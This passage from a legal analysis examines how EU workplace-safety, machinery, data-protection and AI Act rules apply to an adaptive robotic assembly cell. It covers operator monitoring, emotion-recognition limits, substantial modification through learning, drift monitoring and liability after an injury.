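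The cell's own guidance cannot replace this training, even if it resembles the simulations and step-by-step help in INCLUSIVE. The guidance teaches operators to follow the cell, but they most need training for when the cell is wrong. The employer can check whether the training worked by turning off the guidance and asking each operator to deal with a jam.

Under Article 12(2), the employer must also make sure that workers from outside firms, such as cleaners and maintenance contractors, have in fact received instructions. These workers will often have no profile in the cell, so the employer should find out how the cell responds to an unknown person and tell the workers.

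### First inspection and restricted use

Article 5 of the Work Equipment Directive requires an inspection before equipment goes into service where the safety of the equipment depends on how it is installed. The assembly cell is a clear case, because a bench half a metre too close to the arm would make the protective distance useless. A competent person, as defined by national law, must check that the cell is correctly installed and working properly, and the employer must keep a record of the results.

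For an adaptive cell, "working properly" should include the adaptation. The inspector can measure the stopping time at the highest speed the cell can select, take off the wristband to check whether the arm slows down, and start a shift under the wrong profile to see how the cell responds. If the cell uses a learned detector, the detector's surroundings are also part of the installation, so the inspector should test it in the lighting of an ordinary shift, with people wearing their usual work clothes. The record should include the software version and the model's state, because an inspection of one version is little evidence of how the next will behave.

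Article 7 of the same directive requires employers to take full account of ergonomic principles and of workers' position at the machine. The builder has given the cell a range of settings, and the employer has to choose those that suit the people who will use it. The three operators should each try the bench and the handover point before production starts, because an arm that delivers parts at a comfortable height for one may make another reach upwards several hundred times a shift.

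Article 6 restricts the use of equipment that is likely to involve a "specific risk" to the people whose task it is to use it, but the Directive does not define the term. According to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, national reports on the Directive included requests for a definition and for criteria for inspections and inspectors' competence. Without a definition, an employer could argue that a cell with a force-limited arm presents only ordinary risks. Restricting access would still be wiser, because use by the wrong person creates a hazard on an adaptive cell that is rare on other machines. A colleague who covers the bench for ten minutes works at a pace set for someone else and, if the cell learns in service, may also affect how it later adapts to the regular operator.

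### Proposals to change the law

In a 2025 opinion, the European Economic and Social Committee recommended that the EU and its member states guarantee all workers lifelong training for the digital transition, human control over algorithms, and rights to information and consultation on the use of AI in managing work. It was concerned that workers could lose skills and autonomy and be managed by algorithmic systems. The committee can only advise, so its recommendation does not bind the legislators.

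Part of it is already law for machines such as the assembly cell. The Framework Directive requires consultation and training whenever new technology affects safety and health, and an algorithm that sets the pace of work plainly affects both. A new right to consultation would add most where an employer can deny a connection with safety, for example when it uses the cell's output figures to allocate shifts. Human control over algorithms would go further than present law, which allows an algorithm to set an operator's pace as long as the work remains safe and the employer has followed the principles of prevention.

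Neither of these changes would solve the problem of a supplier who will not explain the machine. Parltrack also reports that an evaluation of the Work Equipment Directive led to a call for closer links between that directive and the Machinery Directive. For adaptive machines, the most useful link would be a duty on manufacturers to give employers the information they need for their own risk assessments, including the limits of the adaptation and known gaps in the training data. Employers now have to infer much of this from the general rules on instructions or obtain it by contract, which is easier for a car maker than for a joinery with three employees.

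## Measuring the operator: health data, monitoring and emotion recognition

A machine needs information about its operator to adapt to them. Pressing a button for a slower pace reveals very little about the operator, but a wristband that measures heart rate all day may reveal an illness the operator has never mentioned at work. The EU's machinery and workplace safety laws contain few rules on such measurements, so most of the limits come from data protection law and the AI Act.

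### What machines measure, and how reliably

INCLUSIVE's tests, bodily signals and performance records do not measure strain directly. The machine has to infer it from readings that can have other causes:

| Signal | What the machine infers | What else could explain the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Skill tests and questionnaires | Experience, eyesight, dexterity | Nerves during the test, overconfidence, an old result |
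| Errors and timing | Skill, or fatigue if they worsen during a shift | A bad batch of parts, a new product |
| Gaze, blinking and pupil size | Attention, mental load, drowsiness | Changing light, dry air |
| Heart rate | Effort, strain | Lifting, heat, coffee, medication |
| Skin conductance | Stress or excitement | A hot hall, a loose sensor |

Employers can buy sensors in many forms. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace* (2025) mentions smart earbuds, chest straps and headbands built into hard hats. Muhl's *The challenge of wearable neurodevices for workplace monitoring* examines devices that monitor employees' concentration and emotional responses.

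The tests done before work are the best established. According to Sabattini and colleagues, standard tests of perception, thinking and physical ability have proved reliable. But these tests cannot show how tired an operator will be during a shift months later.

Physiological signals change with mental state, but a wristband may still fail to recognise strain at a workbench. To check INCLUSIVE's measurements, Sabattini and colleagues proposed stressing people with arithmetic tasks, time penalties and competing players, and seeing whether the system detected the stress. In such a test, the researchers know when the stress began. But people doing sums sit still, while an assembler's heart rate also rises from bending and lifting, so a system could pass the test and still misclassify physical effort as strain.

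Even a fairly accurate detector gives many false alarms if strain is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that it flags 85% of strained minutes and 10% of ordinary ones, and that an operator is under strain for 21 minutes of a seven-hour shift. It will correctly flag about 18 minutes and wrongly flag about 40, so more than two-thirds of the assembly cell's slow running will be unnecessary. Combining signals would help, since a rising heart rate together with slower work and more mistakes is better evidence of strain than a rising heart rate alone.

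### Can a safety duty justify the measurement?

Article 14 of the Framework Directive requires measures to ensure that workers receive health surveillance appropriate to the risks they face at work. National law sets the details, but each worker must be able to receive it at regular intervals "if he so wishes". Article 15 adds a duty to protect particularly sensitive groups.

An employer could argue from these articles that its duty to protect workers includes permission to measure their strain with the wristband. The articles also require it to take workers' capabilities into account, strain makes accidents more likely, and an employer cannot respond to strain it does not know about.

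The argument is weak for the assembly cell. Article 14 gives workers a right to periodic check-ups, whereas a production machine takes readings all day, whether or not the worker wants it to. Article 15 specifies who needs protection but does not authorise the employer to find these people by measuring everyone. The employer can also learn about strain by asking operators, and can reduce it with breaks, lower targets or a dial for the pace.

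Measuring operators may not protect those who most need protection. Beta blockers, a common heart medicine, slow the pulse, so the cell could classify an operator who takes them as calm and keep the pace too high. An employer that relied on the wristband to meet Article 15 would then fail to protect one of the groups the article covers.

Sensing can also add to the strain. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* warn that continuous monitoring with wearables may increase stress at work. EU-OSHA lists performance pressure, mistrust and loss of control over the job among the risks of using AI to manage workers. Workplace Insight's *Emotion tracking tech in the workplace puts people’s wellbeing at risk* reports two surveys of 380 employees with experience of technologies that track mental states. Fewer than 10% thought the technologies had improved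 their health, safety or wellbeing. The surveys cover opinions about many different tools, some of which help managers assess performance, so they are only weak evidence about a production cell whose only response is to slow down.

The argument for monitoring operators is stronger where fatigue can cause fatal accidents that no guard can prevent, as with drivers. Even then, the employer needs a legal basis for handling the data, and a general duty to keep people safe does not clearly provide one. The Machinery Directive does not provide one either, because it does not regulate the collection of personal data. A CE-marked machine can therefore still be unlawful to use while its sensors collect data about the operator.

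### Health data and consent at work

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to skill tests, performance records and bodily readings if the employer can link them to a person. It defines health data broadly, and its recitals include information about someone's physiological state, whatever the source. A heart rate that the cell uses to estimate strain is therefore almost certainly health data, though an error count normally is not.

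The GDPR prohibits the processing of health data unless an exception applies. Three exceptions could fit the wristband:

- The worker gives explicit consent. Consent must be free, and an operator who fears for the job can hardly refuse. Workers can also withdraw consent at any time, so the cell has to work without the wristband anyway.
- The employer needs the data to meet its obligations under employment law. EU law, national law or a collective agreement must authorise this and provide safeguards, and the general duties of the Framework Directive do neither in any detail.
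- A professional bound by secrecy needs the data for occupational medicine. This suits a company doctor, but not a robot whose screen the supervisor can see.

A national law or collective agreement that specifies the machine, the data and the safeguards would give the employer the firmest legal basis. Without one, the employer's position depends largely on whether operators can refuse without any disadvantage. The employer will probably also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing starts, because the cell uses new technology to process health data about people who depend on their employer.

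The data must also be necessary for a specific purpose, and the employer may not freely reuse them for another. When Sabattini and colleagues asked partners in the INCLUSIVE project about the benefits of measuring strain, some readily suggested other uses. The machine could report an operator who was losing the ability to do a task, and high strain might indicate harassment. Either use would turn a system meant to help operators into one that also reports on them. The partners also noted that strain can come from someone's personal background, in which case the cell would record the effects of, for example, a divorce or a sick child.

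Sabattini and colleagues therefore wanted the system to use anonymised data, and warned that performance assessments could otherwise lead to dismissal. But anonymity is hard to reconcile with adaptation, because the cell has to match readings to the person at the bench. Removing operators' names does little to hide their identities if only three people use the cell and the shift plan shows who was there.

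Data protection law can restrict such systems even if the data are not in a specially protected category. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes a 2022 case in which the Hungarian data protection authority told Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices. The authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, but required a separate balancing of interests for employees because of their subordinate position. An employer whose production cell tracks operators' errors should expect similar scrutiny.

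### The ban on inferring emotions at work

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission published non-binding guidelines on it two days later, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The ban applies even if the operator consents, and it covers both selling and using such a system, so it binds the cell's builder as well as the factory.

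Under the AI Act's recitals, emotions do not include physical states such as pain and fatigue. The recitals give the example of systems that detect tiredness in pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. The European Commission treats stress differently. In its guidelines, it interprets "emotions" broadly and states that the safety exception does not permit general monitoring of stress levels.

A wristband that detects fatigue is therefore outside the ban, while one that detects stress is probably within it, although both may use the same heart-rate data. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the line between emotion and fatigue thin and expects it to be hard to apply. INCLUSIVE's term "strain" could mean either. A sensible test is what the developers trained the model to recognise. A model trained to distinguish rested people from tired ones detects fatigue, while one trained to distinguish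 calm people from anxious ones detects an emotion, even if the screen labels it differently. In 2017, Sabattini and colleagues described a scenario that included measuring "stress and induced anxiety", which a factory could not lawfully do today without relying on an exception.

The Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, so the ban's scope also depends on what that term means. The GDPR's definition covers only data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification, a condition that the AI Act's definition leaves out. The Commission concludes that the AI Act's term is broader, and its guidelines mention heartbeats and eye tracking. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that a recital of the AI Act ties the term to the GDPR. On that reading, a wristband that cannot identify its wearer would fall outside the ban. The Commission's view is more convincing, because lawmakers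 left the identification condition out of the article and a recital cannot add it.

The safety exception may cover a robot cell, since the Commission would allow employers to measure stress or lack of concentration where these pose a specific danger, for example around dangerous machines. The exception is narrow because the measurement must be strictly necessary and limited in duration and in the people it covers. Employers may rely on it only if no less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose, and they may not use the data to assess performance.

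A well-designed cell is unlikely to meet these conditions. If a separate safety controller stops the arm in time however stressed the operator is, stress poses no specific danger and the exception does not apply. If the builder makes the operator's safety depend on the stress reading, the exception is easier to claim, but the reading is then part of a safety function and is far too unreliable for that use. The exception suits machines that remain dangerous after the manufacturer has done everything possible to make them safe, such as a hand-fed saw.

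The ban on emotion recognition might also apply to the version of the cell that predicts sudden movements. The AI Act defines emotion recognition systems as those that infer "emotions or intentions", but the ban in Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Commission thinks the ban also covers intentions, while the Future of Privacy Forum thinks it may not. If it does, a model that infers from someone's posture that they are about to reach for the arm might need the safety exception, which would fit this use well. But the definition does not include the mere detection of gestures and movements, and predicting the path of a hand is much closer to that than to inferring an intention.

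### The AI Act's employment category

Systems outside the ban may still be high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act. Point 4(b) includes AI intended to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour (see Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Point 1(c) covers emotion recognition that is not banned.

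These Annex III categories still apply to machines after the 2026 amending regulation, because its change for machinery covers only AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1). Annex III systems are high-risk under Article 6(2) because of how they are used. A production cell that evaluates its operator is therefore classified in the same way as office software that does so.

The law is less clear for a system that is high-risk on both grounds, such as a person detector in a listed machine that also evaluates how carefully each operator works. Under Article 2(2), "only" a few listed articles apply to AI in machinery that is high-risk under Article 6(1). Read literally, this would exempt the detector from the employment rules and even from the ban on inferring emotions. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended this. They moved machinery to avoid overlapping product safety rules, and machinery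 law has no equivalent protections for workers, so a builder would be unwise to rely on the literal reading.

The rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027. If the builder has lawfully sold at least one unit of an AI system before that date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. A cell first sold in March 2027 could still be exempt in 2030. The ban on inferring emotions has no such exception.

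It is uncertain how much adaptation the employment category covers. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, are not final. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the Commission reads the category broadly. Giving a novice simpler tasks based on a model's assessment of that person's behaviour fits the category's wording well. Slowing the pace of the same task does not obviously "allocate" anything. Counting errors to choose a help screen is borderline, because the cell monitors performance, but only to adjust how much explanation it gives.

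Article 6(3) exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. However, systems that profile people never qualify. Profiling includes automatically evaluating someone's health or performance at work, so a model that rates its operator will seldom be exempt.

If the category applies, the builder must meet the AI Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data quality and human oversight, and the employer must inform workers and their representatives before using the system. The builder may also need a notified body for emotion recognition under the safety exception.

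### Three versions of the assembly cell

The table compares three versions of the cell, which adapt to the operator's declared skill level, error rate and heart rate respectively. The first uses a fixed rule to choose the screen for each skill level, so it does not use AI to adapt. The other two use a learned model.

| | Declared skill level | Error rate | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Ordinary personal data, unless the profile reveals a disability | Ordinary personal data, but close monitoring of performance | Health data, so the employer needs an exception |
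| Ban on inferring emotions | Does not apply | Does not apply unless the model infers, say, frustration from movements | Does not apply to fatigue, but probably applies to stress |
| High-risk employment category | Does not apply without AI | Likely to apply if the model rates individuals | Likely to apply if readings decide who does which task, less likely if only the pace changes |
| Most useful design choice | Name profiles after the display, such as "large pictures", not the person | Delete the count after each shift and keep it from supervisors | Detect only fatigue, in the wristband itself, and let the operator switch it off |

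The error-rate version uses less sensitive data than the heart-rate version but is closer to the wording of the employment category. A fixed rule that offers help whenever a particular step goes wrong, whoever is at the bench, would let the builder avoid rating anyone.

Local processing means that the wristband or the cell analyses the readings itself and sends nothing to the factory's network or the builder. For example, a wristband could send the cell only the instruction "slower", without the heart rate. Local processing makes misuse and leaks less likely, but the GDPR still applies, because even brief use of the data counts as processing. If the builder collects readings from its customers to improve the model, that is a separate purpose and needs its own legal basis.

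Deleting each reading after use also prevents anyone from compiling a health history. The cell can still keep a safety record of the speeds it selected, without the heart rates behind them. If that record also identifies the operator, though, the slowdowns may reveal who was struggling. Deletion is less effective when the cell learns in service. If it learns how one person's heart rate relates to the right pace, the learned settings are information about that person, even after the readings are deleted.

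An off switch makes consent more credible if the cell remains safe and comfortable without the sensor and supervisors cannot see who has used the switch. But it undermines the claim that the measurement is necessary for safety, because an employer that needed the readings to protect people could not let them opt out. In the assembly cell, a separate controller already protects the operator, so the builder should treat the sensor as an optional comfort feature. The sensor must then detect only fatigue, because the safety exception would not cover detecting stress. Operators who do not want to wear it should be able to set the pace with a dial.

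## When behaviour changes after delivery: who must reassess the machine

The builder of the assembly cell proves that it conforms as delivered, and the employer assesses the risks before first use. Suppose the cell hands over parts at 0.35 metres per second at delivery and a year later has learned to do so at 0.45. Nobody has examined it at the new speed. The builder may believe that its job ended with the sale, while the employer may not realise that the machine has changed.

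EU rules on modified machines grew out of cases like a mechanic fitting a stronger motor to a press, where there is a person who made the change, a date and usually an invoice. When a machine changes its behaviour by learning, there is no such person, date or invoice, and it is not obvious that the rules cover the change.

### Modified machines under the Machinery Directive

The Machinery Directive applies when a machine first reaches the EU market or first goes into use there, and it has no rule on later modifications. According to the European Commission's guide, the Directive applies again only if a modification is so extensive that the result counts as a new machine. The guide gives no precise criteria for this and advises anyone in doubt to ask the national authorities. An employer that modifies a machine to that extent becomes its manufacturer, even without selling it.

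The guide is more specific about importers and distributors who alter a machine for a customer before its first use. The original CE marking stays valid if the manufacturer foresaw or agreed to the change and covered it in the risk assessment, technical file and declaration. If the change is substantial, such as a change of function or performance, and the manufacturer neither foresaw nor agreed to it, the marking becomes invalid and whoever made the change takes on the manufacturer's duties. A cell that has learned to work faster has arguably changed its performance, but the passage is about machines not yet in use, so it applies to the cell only by analogy.

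Under the guide, what a factory must do when it adds or replaces a unit in an existing assembly depends on how far the effects reach. Parts that the change does not affect need no action under the Directive. If the change has a substantial impact on the operation or safety of the whole assembly, the whole assembly may count as new. A factory that replaces the cell's camera with one containing a learned detector would therefore have to reassess the stopping function, but probably not the conveyor.

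The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guidance on EU product law, adds a test of purpose. A product may count as new after major changes meant to alter its original performance, use or design, according to the passage reproduced in *Wesentliche Veränderungen von Produkten* (2023) by DGUV Test, the testing and certification arm of Germany's statutory accident insurers. This wording fits learning badly because nobody intends the change when a cell drifts. Under the guide's 2022 edition, a software update can also make a product new if it changes the original functions or performance in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard or raises the risk.

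Germany has used a more detailed test since 2015, when its labour ministry published an interpretation paper that DGUV Test reprints. Anyone who changes a machine in a way that could affect safety must first find out whether the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk. If it does neither, or if the existing protection is still sufficient, the change is not substantial. Otherwise, they then ask whether a simple device could make the machine safe again. A fixed fence counts as simple, as does a sensor whose signals the existing safety controller can process. The change is normally substantial only if no simple device can make the machine safe.

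Under the German test, whether a change is substantial depends on how hard the danger is to remedy, not on how great it is. If someone raises the arm's speed from 0.5 to 0.92 metres per second, the detection field in the earlier calculation falls about 620 millimetres short. The change is not substantial if the factory can enlarge the field of the scanner it already has. It probably is substantial if the factory needs a second scanner and a new safety program.

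### The Machinery Regulation's definition

In its 2021 proposal, the European Commission noted that owners commonly modify machines to add a function or improve performance. Article 3(16) of the European Union's Machinery Regulation now defines a substantial modification. All five elements in the table must be present:

| Element | Effect | In the assembly cell |
|---|---|---|
| A modification by physical or digital means | Includes software | A new gripper, program or set of training data |
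| After the machine has reached the market or gone into use | Excludes changes in the builder's workshop | A change in the sixth month of production |
| The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it | Leaves planned changes to the original risk assessment | A retraining method that the manual does not mention |
| It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk | Excludes changes that leave the risk the same or lower it | A faster arm, but not a longer protective distance |
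| The risk requires new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength | Excludes dangers that a simple fence can remove | A second scanner that needs a new safety program |

The last element closely resembles the German test. Kirsch's lecture slides, *Die neue Maschinen-VO (EU) 2023/1230* (2025), place the ministry's paper beside the new definition. According to recital 26 of the EU Regulation, repairs and maintenance are not substantial modifications if they do not affect the machine's compliance.

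This element excludes some changes that matter greatly to operators. If new software sets an exhausting pace, no guard or scanner will help, so the change cannot be substantial. Speeding up an arm is also outside the definition if the factory can make it safe by enlarging an existing detection field, since that arguably adds no device. The recital's wording, "new significant protective measures", is broader, but a recital cannot extend the article. A summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing describes an even broader test, based on whether the machine might no longer conform to the essential requirements. An employer that relied on it would treat too many changes as substantial.

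Under Article 18, whoever carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's obligations. That person must make sure the machine complies with the Regulation, carry out the conformity assessment, compile the technical file, sign a new declaration and keep the documents for ten years. If the modification affects only one machine in an assembly, the duties cover only that machine, and the rest need not be retested. An employer that builds a self-evolving safety function into an old cell may need a notified body, even if the cell's builder never needed one.

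Importers and distributors become manufacturers more easily than employers do. Under Article 17, this happens if they modify a product in such a way that its compliance "might be affected". A dealer who resells the cell after retraining its model could therefore take on duties that an employer would not have after the same retraining.

The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) expects the new concepts to have a significant impact because people who modify machines will have to assess the risks, if only to find out whether the modification is substantial. After several upgrades, different companies may each be responsible for their own part of a machine. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* warns that separating these responsibilities can be difficult and recommends an overall risk assessment.

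Official EU guidance on substantial modification is not yet available. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) records "slow progress" on the topic after two meetings, and the four chapters of the Commission's guide that IBF Solutions lists as published do not cover it. Companies can meanwhile use national and industry guidance such as FME's *Transformation of machinery* (2024), a Dutch brochure that explains how to recognise a substantial change and what manufacturers, employers and owners must then do.

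### Can learning be a modification?

The words "by digital means" are broad enough to include learning, and an operator faces the same danger whether an engineer or a model raised the arm's speed. A recital in the new Product Liability Directive ((EU) 2024/2853) supports this view by mentioning substantial modifications that result from an AI system's continuous learning.

Article 18 of the Machinery Regulation imposes its duties on a person who "carries out" a substantial modification, but nobody does so when a model adjusts itself during a shift. It would be absurd to treat the operator whose movements trained the model as the machine's manufacturer. The employer is a slightly better candidate because it left the learning switched on, but it was only using the machine according to the manual.

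The requirement that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change allows at least three readings:

- The builder planned the learning function, so it planned everything the cell learns. No learned change could then ever be substantial, however dangerous.
- The builder foresaw only the particular results that it predicted. Almost every learned change would then be unforeseen, and a harmless one would escape the definition only because it does not raise the risk.
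- The builder foresaw every result within the operating envelope that it assessed, and none outside it.

The last reading fits the Regulation best. Under recital 32, the risk assessment should cover software developments that the manufacturer foresees at the time of sale and risks from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. The definition of a machine's lifetime also includes digital modifications that the manufacturer foresaw. According to Kirsch, the limits that the manufacturer sets must still hold while the machine goes on learning. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. That rule no longer applies directly to machinery, but it shows how the same lawmakers dealt with the same problem.

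If learning takes the cell outside the envelope, the cell is better described as defective than modified. Section 1.2.1 of the Regulation's Annex III required the builder to prevent hazardous changes to the machine's settings, including in the learning phase. If learning can override the limits, the builder did not meet that requirement and the cell did not comply when it was delivered. Under Article 10(9), a manufacturer that has reason to believe a machine does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it and, if it presents a risk, inform the authorities. The Machinery Directive contains no such express duty, although authorities can act against the machine.

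The builder is responsible for the speed cap, but not for everything the cell learns below it. A builder might object to being responsible for ever for a machine it no longer controls, but a properly separated cap does not need its constant attention. The result would be different if somebody in the factory had altered the cap.

### What the employer must keep doing

The employer's duties do not depend on whether a modification is substantial. Article 4(2) of the Work Equipment Directive requires the employer to maintain a machine so that it stays compliant throughout its working life. Under the European Commission's guide, the employer remains responsible for the safety of a whole assembly even where a new unit triggers no duties under machinery law.

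Article 5(2) of the Work Equipment Directive requires two further kinds of inspection by a competent person. If conditions of use cause deterioration that could make a machine dangerous, it needs periodic inspections and, where appropriate, tests. It also needs a special inspection after exceptional events that could affect its safety, such as modification work, accidents or long periods out of use. The employer must keep the results available for the authorities.

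The protection that software provides can deteriorate, although an employer could argue otherwise because the code itself does not. If a factory issues insulated jackets that the cell's detector does not recognise, the detector will miss more people, and periodic inspection is the obvious way to find out. The word "deteriorate" fits less well when the cell speeds up, since production may well improve.

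The Framework Directive covers that case, because Article 6(1) requires employers to adjust their measures to changing circumstances, whatever the cause. German law is more explicit. According to DGUV Test, an employer must repeat the workplace risk assessment after every change to a machine, even one that is not substantial, and check whether the operating instructions are still correct. Even this rule works only if the employer knows about the change, so measured changes, such as a rise in the arm's speed, should also trigger a reassessment.

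### Four changes to the assembly cell

Suppose the builder delivers the cell in February 2027. The builder sets a maximum handover speed of 0.5 metres per second and a detection field of 1,615 millimetres, the distance calculated earlier for that speed.

| Change | Who must act | Main provisions | Useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cell learns to move at 0.45 m/s | The employer checks the workload and whether its assessment covers this speed | Article 6 of the Framework Directive | Speed log, saved states of the model, dated risk assessment |
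| The cell reaches 0.6 m/s | The employer stops it, informs the builder and has it inspected. The builder corrects it and similar units | Article 10(9) of the Machinery Regulation, Article 5(2) of the Work Equipment Directive | Speed log, data on safety decisions, the builder's proof that learning could not change the limit |
| The employer retrains the person detector | The employer assesses and inspects the cell, and becomes its manufacturer if the change is substantial | Article 18 of the Machinery Regulation, Article 5(2) of the Work Equipment Directive | Training data, tests before and after, reasons for the decision |
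| The builder sends a software update | The builder assesses the update, and the employer inspects the cell before production resumes | Articles 10 and 18 of the Machinery Regulation, Article 5(2) of the Work Equipment Directive | Version log, description of the changes, updated declaration |

In the first case, lawyers could disagree about whether the employer has to do anything. If its assessment already covers handovers at up to 0.5 metres per second, the employer doesn't need to recalculate the stopping distance. But the workload may have changed. If the arm travels 0.9 metres to the operator, the higher speed saves about 0.6 seconds per part. In a shift with seven hours of work and an original cycle of 20 seconds, the operator could receive about 37 more parts. The employer should at least ask the operators whether they can cope with the extra parts.

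At 0.6 metres per second, the arm needs 0.46 seconds to stop, and the detection field should be about 1,754 millimetres. The actual field is almost 140 millimetres too short. The builder will probably be responsible, but it may claim that a technician in the factory changed the cap. The log of software versions and interventions would help settle this. If the learning program could overwrite the cap without leaving an entry, a missing entry would not prove that the technician changed it, and the builder would have to explain the poor design.

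Retraining can make a machine safer for most people but more dangerous for a few. Suppose a detector misses one approach in 10,000, whether people walk upright or bend down, and the employer retrains it to recognise people in winter jackets. The retrained detector misses one in 50,000 approaches by people walking upright, but one in 2,000 by people bending down. If people bend down in one approach in ten, the overall miss rate has fallen by about a third, but the rate for those bending down is five times as high as before. An employer that checked only the overall rate would conclude that the risk had fallen.

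Whether this retraining is a substantial modification depends on the rest of the cell. If a conventional scanner already stops the arm, the cell needs no new protection. If the detector is the only protection, the employer may have to add a scanner and change the safety controller, in which case the employer becomes the manufacturer. When an outside consultant does the retraining, lawyers can disagree about who "carries out" the modification, because the consultant does the technical work but the employer orders it and puts the cell back into use. A contract can settle who bears the cost, but it does not bind the authorities.

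The employer can avoid much of this uncertainty by buying a cell whose builder has planned for retraining. The builder would supply the procedure, the permitted data, a set of tests and a limit that retraining cannot change. Any retraining that follows the procedure would then be foreseen.

A supplier's update raises the question of how early a manufacturer must have foreseen the change. If planning it at any time were enough, builders could never substantially modify their own machines, because they always plan their own updates. Recital 32 suggests the cutoff is the time of sale, so a builder that invents a riskier function in 2029 should have to carry out a new conformity assessment for the cells that receive it. But the definition sets no cutoff, and builders will probably argue that planning at any time is enough.

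Updates from the maker of a component are harder still to manage. If the company that supplied the detector updates it over the internet, the cell's builder may not know that the stopping function has changed. The employer may not know either if the update arrives overnight. Both should insist in their contracts that nobody can install safety software remotely without their agreement. Few AI systems keep learning in use, as Cristal Standards notes, so employers are more likely to face updates and retraining than a machine that learns as it runs.

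### How to notice a change

The simplest method is to log what the machine does. For the assembly cell, the log should include the speed of each handover, the stopping time, the protective distance and the model version. The speed should come from a separate sensor, because a faulty model may report the commanded speed instead of the actual speed.

A log only helps if someone acts on it, so the employer should set alarm thresholds. Any breach of a safety limit must stop the arm immediately. Gradual changes within the limits call for a less drastic response, because dangerous drift is rare and so most alarms will be false, as with the strain readings. Eide and Holt, whose framework for monitoring autonomous systems also relies on alarms, conclude that weak signals should trigger responses that cause little disruption. In a factory, the cell could return to its slowest profile until a supervisor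 has checked it.

They also propose setting aside a single bad result until a second observation or a check of the measurement confirms it. Otherwise, bad results from sensor faults would accumulate over the years until a sound machine had no permission to do anything. Waiting for confirmation is sensible for trends, but it would be dangerous when the detector appears to have missed a person. In that case, the cell should stop before anyone investigates.

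Periodic retests have to be frequent enough to detect a change before it makes the protection inadequate. Suppose the detection field is adequate for speeds up to 10% above the present one, and the cell becomes 1% faster each week. The cell will exceed that limit in the tenth week, so a quarterly test would come about three weeks too late. A test every four weeks would find an increase of about 8% in the eighth week, while there is still time to act.

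Retesting a learned detector by walking towards the arm takes too many trials. Even if its miss rate worsens from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, an employee would need about 3,000 walks for a 95% chance of seeing a miss. The builder can test the detector better by running it on a library of recorded approaches. With 30,000 recordings, it would miss the person in about three before the change and about 30 after it, an increase that is easy to detect.

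The library works well for models that learn or receive updates. The employer learns nothing new by using it to test a frozen model, which always gives the same results on the same recordings. Somebody has to make new recordings with the present staff, clothing and lighting to find out whether a frozen model still suits the factory. Eide and Holt also distinguish between changes in the system and changes in its surroundings. If the surroundings have changed, they would have the machine certified again for the new conditions, since the original tests are no longer a valid reference. They would also add every confirmed failure to the tests for the next certification, so that a new version cannot pass by doing well on different examples.

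A continuously updated safety case combines these methods. It extends the assurance cases that Adler and Klaes propose by linking each assumption to a measurement. For example, the claim that the arm stops in time might depend on a stopping time below 0.40 seconds, and the claim that the detector recognises everyone might depend on a list of approved work clothes. When a measurement leaves its range, the claim that depends on it lapses until someone reassesses it. The method can only catch changes in assumptions that someone has thought of and can measure.

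Evidence that such monitoring prevents injuries is scarce. Eide and Holt present a design rather than the results of a trial. A useful trial would introduce small changes into test cells and measure how many the monitoring detects, how quickly it detects them and how many false alarms it raises.

### After an injury

Suppose the cell has reached 0.6 metres per second in March 2028, and the arm breaks an operator's wrist before it can stop. The employer must review its risk assessment and have the cell inspected before using it again. If the operator is unfit for work for more than three working days, the employer must also enter the accident in the list that the Framework Directive requires. The employer should save the model's current state as evidence before anyone restarts or resets the cell.

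The labour inspectorate will look mainly at the employer. It will check whether the employer's assessment mentioned a maximum speed, whether anyone read the log, and whether operators complained that the arm had become faster. An employer that ignored an alarm for three weeks is in a much worse position than one that checked the speed every month but received false readings from the cell. National law determines the penalties.

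Market surveillance authorities will look mainly at the builder. They can demand the technical file, the data on safety decisions and, if they need it, access to the embedded software. If they find that the learning program could overwrite the speed cap, they can require the builder to correct every unit of that model, not just the one that injured the operator. Once the builder has reason to believe the cells do not comply, it must act without waiting for the authorities. According to Kirsch, member states had until 20 October 2026 to draw up penalties for breaches of the Regulation.

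Market surveillance authorities may take a long time to reach the builder. The European Commission acknowledged at its expert group's April 2026 meeting that they lack resources, and it planned to propose a revision of the rules in the third quarter of 2026. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), a summary by the construction equipment industry, describes the revision as part of a wider European Product Act package. Stakeholders at the meeting wanted accident statistics to separate design failures from misuse. That will be difficult for learning machines because an accident can belong in both categories, for example when a machine's arm becomes too fast because operators moved with exaggerated care to influence the model.

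### Who pays for the injury

The injured operator may be able to claim compensation from the builder under the new Product Liability Directive. It applies to products that reach the market or go into use after 9 December 2026, so it covers a cell delivered in February 2027. A cell delivered between 10 December 2026 and 19 January 2027 falls under the old machinery law and the new liability law. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive does not cover the factory's lost production or damage to property used exclusively for work.

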